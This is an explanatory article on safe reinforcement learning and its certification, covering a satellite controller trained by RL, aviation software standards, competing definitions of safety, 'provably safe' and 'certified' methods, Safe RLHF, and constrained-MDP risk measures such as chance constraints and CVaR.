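# Standard definitions and certification requirements for safe reinforcement learning

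## Reinforcement learning, safety engineering and certification

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of RL concerned with keeping the agent from causing harm, both while it learns and after it goes into service.

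Engineers want to use RL in machines that can injure people or destroy expensive equipment. In aviation and several other industries, such machines need certification, meaning formal approval by an authority or a body it recognises, before anyone may operate them. No authority has yet published a standard for showing that a controller trained with RL is safe. Part of the reason is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have had little contact. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, found minimal interaction between the two groups, whose methods, standards and cultures differ.

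### The learning loop

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that went into orbit in January 2025, turns itself with three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite's body turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to command those wheels, uploaded it to the satellite, and used it to turn the satellite to a chosen orientation.

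Once a second, on-board software collects 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the wheel speeds. These numbers are the agent's observation of the satellite's state. The network converts them into an action, which consists of three torque commands, one for each wheel. The satellite moves, and the loop repeats. The policy is the rule that leads from observation to action. Here the policy is the network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights.

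Training also needs a reward function, written by the designers, which returns a single number after each action. A simple reward for this task would be the negative of the pointing error, so that every second spent off target lowers the total. The agent is trained to achieve a high return, which is the reward added up over a whole episode (here, one manoeuvre), and the best torque for the next second may be a poor start to the manoeuvre. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the goal sooner.

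The agent has to discover for itself which torque to command. It must keep trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, which is called exploration, or it will settle on the first tolerable behaviour it finds. Many algorithms exist for using the results to improve the policy. Policy-gradient methods run a batch of episodes and then adjust the weights slightly so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. Value-based methods estimate the return to expect from each action in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In both cases, the designers choose the reward, the environment and the algorithm, and the optimisation determines the behaviour.

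Exploration is also why most training happens in a simulator. An untrained policy issues more or less random commands, which are too risky to try on a real satellite. All of InnoCube's training took place on the ground. Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite during training, for instance changing its moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis, so that the policy would not depend on one exact set of values. However, a simulator can't include properties of the real system that its builders don't know about. Shortly before launch, the team discovered that the wheels should not run between −350 and 350 revolutions per minute, because speed estimates in that range can be inaccurate, and had to change the controller's design. The difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and in the real system is called the simulation-to-reality gap. InnoCube's policy transferred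 successfully and performed steadily over repeated manoeuvres in orbit, which is still unusual. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 application papers and found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of an RL problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Lu and colleagues write it as

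$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, P, r, \gamma, H \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $H$ is the number of steps, which may be infinite. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

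$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, and earlier history adds nothing. Real sensors seldom deliver a state as complete as that. During the experiments InnoCube worked out its orientation from its gyroscope alone, and the 39 numbers include readings from the previous second as well as the current one. Researchers call a problem with incomplete observations partially observable.

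Because $J$ is an average, a policy that points well in 999 manoeuvres and tumbles in the thousandth can score higher than a slower policy that never tumbles, depending on how heavily the reward function penalises a tumble. The formula also has no separate term for harm, so harm counts only if the designers include it in $r$ or use a constrained MDP, which tracks unsafe events separately and limits their expected total.

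### How safety engineers work

Safety engineers start from the harm a system could cause and work backwards to its design. The National Academies take their definitions from an international guide on writing safety standards, which defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. This level may differ for the same aircraft in military and commercial service. In commercial jet aviation, it is very low. The fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

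Safety engineering starts with a list of hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions. For each hazard, engineers estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. Where the risk is too high, they write a requirement, a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. Designers build to the requirement, and engineers verify by test, analysis or inspection that the result meets it. For example, InnoCube's operators limited each experiment to 15 minutes as a safety and power constraint once the satellite could run commands unsupervised. The hazard was presumably a satellite running low on power with nobody in contact. An engineer can verify the 15-minute limit by testing a timer.

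Engineers assign each part of a system an assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed and checked. In aviation, the level depends on the worst consequence of a failure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that the level determines which of the standard's objectives apply and how much independence the work needs. Other industries use safety integrity levels, which run from 1 for the least critical functions to 4 for the most critical. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A DO-178C level describes the rigour of the process, not a measured failure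 rate, and this distinction matters when a component has plenty of test statistics but very little conventional process behind it.

### Regulations, standards, means of compliance and certificates

Regulations come from authorities with legal powers. For aircraft, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Regulatory material tends to specify the required result and leave the method open. For equipment in safety-related avionics, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) cites paragraphs 1301 and 1309 of EASA's certification specifications. In essence, paragraph 1309 requires failures with worse effects to be less probable.

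A standard is a technical document that a committee of specialists agrees on and publishes, and it is not binding by itself. The standard DO-178C gains its force because the FAA and EASA accept it as a means of compliance, a method for showing that software meets their requirements. An applicant may propose a different method but must persuade the authority that it is adequate. The regulation already applies to learned controllers, but the accepted means of compliance does not suit them.

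*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines certification as a procedure in which an independent body confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets the requirements set for it. By this definition, a developer cannot certify its own policy, and the requirements must be specified before certification is possible. Machine-learning papers often use "certified" more loosely, to describe a mathematical bound on a network's output. Such a bound may be useful evidence, but it does not mean that an independent body has approved the system.

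### Why a learned policy fits badly

InnoCube carries both a conventional controller and a learned one, so the two can be compared on the same satellite. The conventional controller computes torque from a short formula, in which one term corrects the pointing error in proportion to its size and another damps the rotation in proportion to its rate. Engineers set the two gains by hand, to 0.00399 and 0.0149, and scaled them to about a fifth of those values for the axis around which the satellite turns most easily. A reviewer can explain why each term is in the code.

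DO-178C requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this ensures that every line has a purpose and every requirement is addressed. Engineers can trace the code that runs a neural network without much trouble, but this achieves little because the code is generic arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight exists because of a requirement. For critical software, DO-178C also requires structural tests that exercise every condition contributing to a decision in the code. A neural network's code contains hardly any such decisions, so complete coverage reveals almost nothing about what the satellite will do.

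*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can learn from aviation, quotes an aviation report on neural networks that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A network with fixed weights, run without random sampling, gives the same torques for the same 39 input numbers every time, so the paper goes too far in treating the network's output as non-deterministic too. The statistical part is how the requirement reaches the weights, which in RL happens through the reward, the environment and the training procedure. A flaw in any of these can produce a policy that runs exactly as built and still does the wrong thing. Tambon and colleagues conclude that, for machine learning in general, specifications that used to cover only code must now also cover the data and the learning process.

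### What sets reinforcement learning apart from supervised learning

Much of the early guidance on certifying machine learning focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* describes one influential case, a runway detector that EASA studied with the company Daedalean. Their report recommended separate checks on the data, the learning process and the finished model. The data should be traceable to its origins and cover the intended operations. This advice is sensible for a detector but applies only partly to RL.

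An engineer can measure a detector's error rate by counting its mistakes on a set of labelled images. On ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, researchers regard a 5 per cent error rate as excellent, whereas safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies consider that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because the first figure measures mistakes per photograph and the second measures failures of a subsystem. An engineer cannot count a satellite controller's errors in the same way, because there is no labelled right torque for a satellite halfway through a turn. Many different commands could be part of a good manoeuvre, and an engineer can judge them only by where the whole sequence leads.

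Actions that look acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. Each of InnoCube's wheels can deliver at most 2 millinewton-metres of torque and store at most 30 millinewton-metre-seconds of angular momentum. Fifteen seconds of full torque from rest would bring a wheel to its limit and leave the satellite turning end over end at about 40 degrees a second. A check that examined each of the fifteen commands alone would pass them all, because each is within the permitted range.

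Tambon and colleagues point out that RL has no fixed dataset, because the agent generates its data continuously by interacting with the environment. An auditor who traces the training data will find that an earlier version of the policy produced it in a simulator. If the designers find a fault and change the reward, the retrained policy will visit different states, and test records from the old policy may no longer cover them.

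Requirements for a learned policy have to apply to its behaviour, its training and the system around it, because they cannot be tied to individual lines of the policy. Designers can limit what the policy may do, or how often it may do it. They can specify the reward and document the reasons for it, and show how closely the simulator matches the real system. They can install a shield or a backup controller between the policy and the motors. InnoCube uses a simple mechanism of this kind, software that monitors the telemetry and switches the learned controller off when a reading passes a safety limit. Designers can also let a person override the system in time to prevent harm, and keep evidence that links every hazard to a requirement, a design choice and a test result. What each of these measures has to achieve depends on what the designers mean by "safe", and researchers do not agree on a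 definition.

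## Competing definitions of safety and proposals for a common one

Later surveys still use the definition of safe RL from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). The survey defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to achieve "reasonable system performance" and/or respect safety constraints, during learning and/or deployment. Each "and/or" has three readings, so the sentence contains nine definitions. The strictest requires both reasonable performance and respect for the constraints, during both learning and deployment. One of the loosest requires only reasonable performance in deployment. A satellite controller that tumbled thousands of times in simulation but now points fairly well would meet it, even if it had no safety constraints.

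García and Fernández needed a broad definition because the literature they were surveying had no established taxonomy. Some researchers had equated risk with the variance of the return, some with the worst possible return, and others with the probability of entering an error state. Risk did not have to involve physical damage. The survey also includes the winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control contest, whose designers started training from copies of error-free teacher policies. This made learning faster and, as a side effect, reduced crashes.

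The survey divides methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Changing what the agent optimises can change which policy it chooses. In an example that García and Fernández take from Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 every time (ignoring a small term common to both). An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy and occasionally gets 44, while one that maximises the worst case picks the second and gives up one point on average. Most safety engineers would presumably make that trade, but planning for the worst case can make an agent too cautious. Gaskett found a worst-case learning method extremely pessimistic in a simulated world with a cliff.

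### Five definitions in one review

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five definitions of safety:

- protection from danger, or being unlikely to cause it (from the Oxford dictionary);
- control of recognised dangers, so that the risk is acceptable (from Wikipedia);
- never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe;
- acting, reasoning and generalising in line with human desires;
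- reversibility, meaning that the agent can get back to the states it has visited.

These definitions conflict in simple cases. A rover that bumps into an astronaut can reverse its movement by backing away, but it has still caused danger. A spacecraft cannot recover the propellant it burns, so a strict reading of reversibility would rule out a routine manoeuvre.

The idea of reversibility comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Many exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can eventually lead from any state to any other. Most physical systems are not ergodic, because they break. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider only policies that preserve the ability to return with at least a set probability, and they tested this approach on a problem of exploring Martian terrain. Gu and colleagues leave the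 probability out of their summary, which turns a limit on risk into an absolute rule. The paper reports that imposing even the original constraint exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use an approximation that is safe but may explore less than it could.

Gu and colleagues adopt a list of aims as their review's own definition, including optimising costs, avoiding attacks by adversaries, reducing risk and "controlling agents to be safe". The last item makes the definition circular. Their mathematical formulation, the constrained MDP, is much more specific. It sets a budget for expected total cost, although none of the five verbal definitions mentions a cost or a budget.

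Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, use "safety" in another sense. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that a safety property guarantees that something bad will not happen. Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can repair it. For example, "no wheel ever exceeds its speed limit" is a safety property. A budget for expected cost is not, because expected cost is an average over all possible runs and no single run can break it. A policy can therefore stay within its budget and still occasionally do what the designers wanted to prevent.

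### Four meanings and a working definition

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find four meanings of "safe" in the literature and call the term "heavily overloaded". It can mean that the agent performs consistently in varied conditions, that it keeps to constraints, that its objective matches what people really want, or that it accepts human intervention. Recent work mostly concerns constraints, but the idea of intervention has a longer history. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's early warning that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

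A system can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. A satellite could keep all its wheels within their limits and still point at the wrong star if someone entered the wrong target in the reward function. An operator could respond by switching the controller off, but that would not correct the objective. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider human intervention mandatory for every real-world application, but they do not think it is enough on its own to make an agent safe.

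Their working definition keeps García and Fernández's sentence and adds that the system must have the right objectives and a mechanism for humans to intervene. This is more demanding, but an assessor still could not apply it. It does not specify what level of performance is "reasonable" or who should decide. The word "important" limits the definition to problems in which people care about safety, which helps a survey author decide which papers to include but gives an assessor no test to apply to a policy. Both instances of "and/or" also remain, so a policy with acceptable performance, a sensible reward and an off switch would meet the definition without any safety constraint.

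The conditions that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add include no test for whether the objectives are right and no time limit for intervention. One of InnoCube's wheels can go from rest to its momentum limit in 15 seconds. An off switch that an operator can reach only when the satellite next passes over a ground station would count as a mechanism for intervention, but it would work too late to prevent this.

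### Safe exploration and robustness

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explores an unknown map. It starts from a small set of places that are safe and tries a new move only when it has enough information to conclude that the move meets the safety constraint. "Safe exploration" here means having no accidents during training. In much other work on safe RL, the agent learns from accidents during training, and only the finished policy has to behave well.

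Surveys disagree on how to classify the same technique. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) drops the "or" from García and Fernández's definition and requires agents to satisfy constraints "during training and deployment". It lists Lagrange multipliers among the techniques that enforce constraints during learning. With a Lagrange multiplier, the training procedure penalizes cost and increases the penalty whenever cost exceeds a set limit. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) place constrained methods of this type in the weakest of their three classes, because the agent can try any action while it learns and may be unsafe, especially at the start. Their description is more accurate, because a penalty that increases only after the agent exceeds the limit cannot prevent that violation.

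Accident-free training matters more when a system learns in the physical world than when it learns in a simulator. InnoCube's policy explored only in a simulator, so its operators had little reason to demand accident-free training. A robot that continues to learn in a warehouse can cause real accidents. Even accident-free training does not guarantee safety in service, because the finished policy may encounter conditions that it never explored.

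"Robust" causes a similar confusion. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define robust RL as coping with all relevant sources of uncertainty, in the environment and in the other information the agent receives. A common method is to maximise the return in the worst of a set of possible environments. This protects whatever the reward function measures. For example, InnoCube's training on varied moments of inertia should help the satellite to point well if its real inertia differs from the estimate. But if the reward function omitted a hazard, the policy could reliably run into it across the whole range of inertias. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez nevertheless use their working definition for both safe and robust RL.

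### "Provably safe"

Krasowski and colleagues sort safe RL methods by the strength of their guarantees. Methods with soft constraints teach the agent to prefer safe behaviour, without a formal guarantee. Probabilistic methods estimate how likely an action is to be safe, and will sometimes allow an unsafe one. They reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation. They explicitly exclude work that only verifies a policy after training, even if it proves that the finished controller never breaks a rule.

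The proof relies on checking each action before the system carries it out. A safety function calculates a set of states guaranteed to contain every state the action could lead to. It approves the action only if all of those states are safe and at least one further safe action is available from each. If the system starts in a state that passes this test, some sequence of approved actions will keep it safe until the episode ends. The check never approves a harmful action, though it may reject harmless ones. In experiments with an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues tested kept the system safe.

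Provably safe RL is applicable, the authors say, only with a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, including measurement noise and the designers' own ignorance. This condition is hard to meet. For example, it was discovered late that InnoCube's wheel-speed estimates could be inaccurate. A proof based on an earlier model with accurate estimates would have been mathematically correct but would not have applied to the satellite. In practice, researchers also weaken the specification. They may prove "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause, so a provably safe car can still be in a collision.

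*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses "provably safe" for updates to an existing policy. It looks for a region of network weights in which every policy is safe. The paper defines a policy as safe if its preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists, and an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state. This standard is strict for a policy that always takes its preferred action, but it does not cover one that sometimes picks other actions at random, as most policies do when they explore.

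### "Certified"

For regulators, certification requires written confirmation from an independent body. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses the word for a statistical guarantee about training data. The paper concerns offline RL, in which a policy learns only from recorded episodes. Some of these episodes are unsafe, meaning their total cost exceeded the budget.

Their method filters the recordings. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each, and a network learns from these choices to score individual states. Each recorded episode's score is the average of its states' scores. The labeller then judges whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over budget, and a statistical test uses the answers to look for a score threshold above which few unsafe episodes remain. If no threshold passes, the method issues no certificate and uses a cautious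 selection instead. Finally, a new policy learns to imitate the selected episodes.

With Haroon and Fleming's settings, the procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. They say that they certify the training set, not the policy. On 15 simulated tasks, they obtained certificates for four, and all four policies kept their average cost within budget. So did eight of the eleven policies without a certificate. One of the other three, for a simulated swimmer, had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A missing certificate was therefore weak evidence that a policy was unsafe, and four successes are too few to establish that a certificate is strong evidence of a safe one. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments did not include human labelling mistakes.

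The 10 per cent figure limits the chance that a run of the procedure produces a wrong certificate. It does not limit the chance that a certificate, once issued, is wrong, which is what someone who receives one wants to know. If the procedure issued only 12 certificates in 100 runs and 6 of them were wrong, it would be well within its guarantee, yet half of its certificates would be wrong. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that this can happen where certificates are rare.

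### Harmful text as a cost

Since 2023, "safe RL" has also referred to a way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Training then maximises average reward while holding average cost below a threshold, which is the same constrained form that an engineer might use for a satellite.

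Unlike a wheel's speed, which an engineer can measure, the harmfulness of an answer is a judgement, and the cost model is a neural network that predicts it. Even when annotators answered separate questions, they agreed about safety only 66.53 per cent of the time, up from 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model also makes errors. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock. The reply says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to keywords and to the use of comparisons in training. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the model still has to learn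 that one is worse. Five answers make ten pairs but have only five "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels instead, and it matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They counted any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. Other teams could reasonably define unsafe information differently, so a model that meets one team's constraint might violate another's.

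"Certifiable" in the paper's title refers to a theorem that, with a large enough penalty, the best possible policy exceeds the threshold for average cost by at most a small margin. The paper notes that this does not protect individual answers, because many harmless replies can make up for a dangerous one. Training may also fail to find the best policy, and in practice the paper uses a moderate penalty without calculating how large the theorem requires it to be.

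Other researchers have changed the type of guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires high confidence in meeting the limit and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The high-confidence method comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which plots the harmfulness of test answers using its own trained cost model. The plot is evidence that the scores are low, but statistical confidence in the scores cannot establish that the answers are harmless, because that depends on how good the cost model is.

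### How safety engineers define safety

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions of safety in three vehicle standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where society's moral concepts determine what is unreasonable. It implicitly assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 keeps this definition but extends it to hazards that arise from incomplete specifications or technical limitations. These would seem to include hazards from a policy that faithfully maximises a badly written reward. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the vehicle's total risk, including damage to property and the environment. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in its safety case, the developers'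 structured argument that it is safe, so the developers have considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means.

Koopman and Widen argue that none of these definitions adequately covers how driverless taxis have behaved. In San Francisco, taxis that could not determine what to do stopped in the road to avoid a crash and obstructed emergency crews. The fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of interference. Nobody showed definitively that any of them had injured a person, and a count of collisions would miss most of them. In another case, regulators required a recall because a driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen say people would probably regard automated law-breaking as an unreasonable risk even if rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions.

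They propose a set of linked definitions. A *loss* is any adverse outcome, including harm to society. *Risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to the people affected. A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is *acceptable* if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". They advise against using the word "safe" alone. Koopman had put an earlier version, *Proposed new definitions for safety (Draft)* (2024), in the public domain so that standards bodies could adopt it. In the draft, constraints applied only to risk, and the definition of "acceptable" did not include a safety case. The final version is stricter on both points, since developers must provide an argument and evidence, and they cannot dismiss a rule about stop signs because it does not reduce risk.

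Koopman and Widen describe safety as a constrained optimisation problem with many dimensions, which sounds much like a constrained MDP. However, an RL researcher usually takes the cost function as given and looks for a policy that satisfies the resulting constraints. For Koopman and Widen, choosing the constraints is a large part of the work, and the people who may suffer the losses have a say in it. They also want constraints on who is harmed. In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double, which would count as an improvement under a single budget for expected deaths.

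*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a related concern within RL, that a policy with the best average outcome for a population can leave some individuals worse off than under the status quo. The paper treats this as a safety problem. Safety in this sense is hard to verify because nobody can observe how the same person fares under both policies.

The proposed definitions also have weaknesses. Stakeholders may want incompatible things, and Koopman and Widen do not explain who decides between them. A developer can never be certain of having found "all" the constraints. Koopman and Widen accept that designers cannot assess every risk in advance, so they require safety engineering to continue throughout the system's life. They wrote the definitions for automated vehicles and present them as the start of a discussion.

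### One definition or a common template

A standards committee could try to agree on one definition of a safe policy. The main argument for a single definition is that vague terms are easy to abuse. Koopman and Widen warn that companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading of a definition makes compliance cheapest, and "reasonable system performance" can be read in many ways. But a precise definition would exclude a lot of useful work. If "safe" required hard guarantees during training and operation, no system without a complete model could qualify, however good its record. A definition based on a limit on expected cost would be too weak for failures that must never happen.

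Recent descriptions of the field mostly leave the developer to choose a definition of safety. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes the goal as a policy that performs well and "satisfies specified safety criteria", which may be costs, risk measures or probabilistic guarantees. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to "respecting safety requirements" and adds that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, or unacceptable even during training.

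A standard template would require anyone who calls a policy safe to state what must hold, when, with what probability and under which assumptions. The table applies these four questions to claims from the literature.

| Source | What must hold | When | With what probability | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | The agent can return to earlier states | While exploring | At least a chosen level | The agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound |
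| Krasowski and colleagues | The system stays in safe states | Training and operation | Always | The model covers all relevant real behaviour, and the starting state is provably safe |
| *SafeAdapt* | The preferred action is safe | Deployment | Always | The labels for unsafe states are right, and the policy takes no random actions |
| Pandit and colleagues | The average harm score stays near or below a threshold | After training | No limit for single answers | The cost model is accurate, and training finds the best policy |
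| Haroon and Fleming | At most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe | Before the policy learns | At most a 10 per cent chance of wrongly certifying | The labels are right, and the 200 episodes are a random sample |

In paper titles, "safe", "provably safe", "certifiable" and "certified" are used for quite different claims, and a reader can see this without working through the proofs. A weakness of the template is that a developer can make almost any claim true by adding assumptions. Koopman and Widen removed the phrase "in a given environment" from their definition of a safety case because an autonomous vehicle has to respond acceptably even outside the conditions it was designed for. A template should therefore also require the developer to say how the system will detect that an assumption has failed and what it will do next.

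A completed entry for a satellite, with invented figures, might read: "While the learned controller is in command, the rotation rate stays below 5 degrees a second in at least 999 of 1,000 manoeuvres, provided the moments of inertia are within 15 per cent of their modelled values. If the rate exceeds the limit, on-board software switches the controller off." An engineer could test a claim of this form, and an assessor could reject it.

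The template provides no way to judge whether 999 in 1,000 is good enough, or whether rotation rate is the right thing to limit. Koopman and Widen's definition of "acceptable" is more useful for that, because it covers the whole set of constraints and the people who set them. The two proposals complement each other, and a committee could adopt both without first agreeing on what "safe" means. It would still need to know which mathematical constraints can support an entry such as "always" or "999 in 1,000", since a limit on average cost supports neither.

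## Safety constraints and what each one guarantees

Researchers most often state a safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which every action brings a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the solution as the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep expected total cost within a budget $d$:

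$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Designers can add more cost functions, each with its own budget. Because cost is separate from reward, they don't have to decide beforehand how much reward makes up for a unit of harm, as they would if the reward function included a penalty.

The budget in a CMDP limits the expected cost per episode, so it can permit rare episodes with very high costs. Suppose the budget is 25 and costs are not discounted. Policy A incurs a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B incurs no cost in 99 per cent of episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the other 1 per cent. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the constraint, and if B earns slightly more reward, it is the better solution to the CMDP. Most engineers would prefer A if 25 represented scratched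 paint and 2,500 a wrecked vehicle.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 2,500 at step 500 adds only about 16 to the discounted total, so a policy that wrecked the vehicle at that point in every episode would be within budget. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves discounting out of one of its safety constraints because, in many engineering applications, future threats are often as important as present ones.

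### Which constraints rule out policy B

The table shows whether each policy satisfies the main alternative constraints. $C$ is the total undiscounted cost of an episode. The two per-step rows are based on 100-step episodes with cost spread evenly across the steps, so A incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step and B incurs a cost of 25 at every step of a bad episode.

| Constraint | In symbols | Policy A | Policy B |
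|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (CMDP) | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | Meets | Meets |
| Chance constraint, 5 per cent | $\Pr(C > 25) \le 0.05$ | Meets | Meets |
| Chance constraint, 0.5 per cent | $\Pr(C > 25) \le 0.005$ | Meets | Fails |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le 25$ | Meets (25) | Fails (500) |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | $\Pr(C \le 25) = 1$ | Meets | Fails |
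| Expected cost at every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le 1$ for all $t$ | Meets | Meets |
| Almost-sure limit at every step | $\Pr(c_t \le 1) = 1$ for all $t$ | Meets | Fails |
| Temporal-logic rule: "never any cost", in 95 per cent of episodes | $\Pr(\mathbf{G}\,(c_t = 0)) \ge 0.95$ | Fails | Meets |

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens. Chow and colleagues consider it particularly useful when failure is a well-defined state, such as a collision with an obstacle. However, it does not limit how bad the failure is. Policy B would still pass the 5 per cent test if its bad episodes cost 2.5 million.

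Whether a policy is acceptable also depends on what counts as a violation. In the second row of the table, a violation is a total cost above 25, and policy A never exceeds that limit. In the last row, any cost is a violation, so A violates the constraint in every episode and only policy B is acceptable.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the worst cases. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as

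$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C) = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\eta)^{+}\right]\right)$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the cost that separates the worst cases from the rest. For policy B and the worst 5 per cent, that is 0, and the formula gives 25 divided by 0.05, or 500. Put more simply, a fifth of B's worst 5 per cent of episodes cost 2,500 and the others cost nothing.

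Learning from rare events is difficult. If a policy exceeds its limit in 2 per cent of episodes, a batch of 100 contains about two examples. Tangri and Calliess therefore use the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of cost over the whole batch. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, and it leads to the constraint

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (d - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le d$$

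Every policy that meets this constraint also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit meets the chance constraint. The reverse does not hold. Policy B exceeds the budget in only 1 per cent of episodes, but it fails the Cantelli test at 5 per cent because its mean is at the budget and its variance is large.

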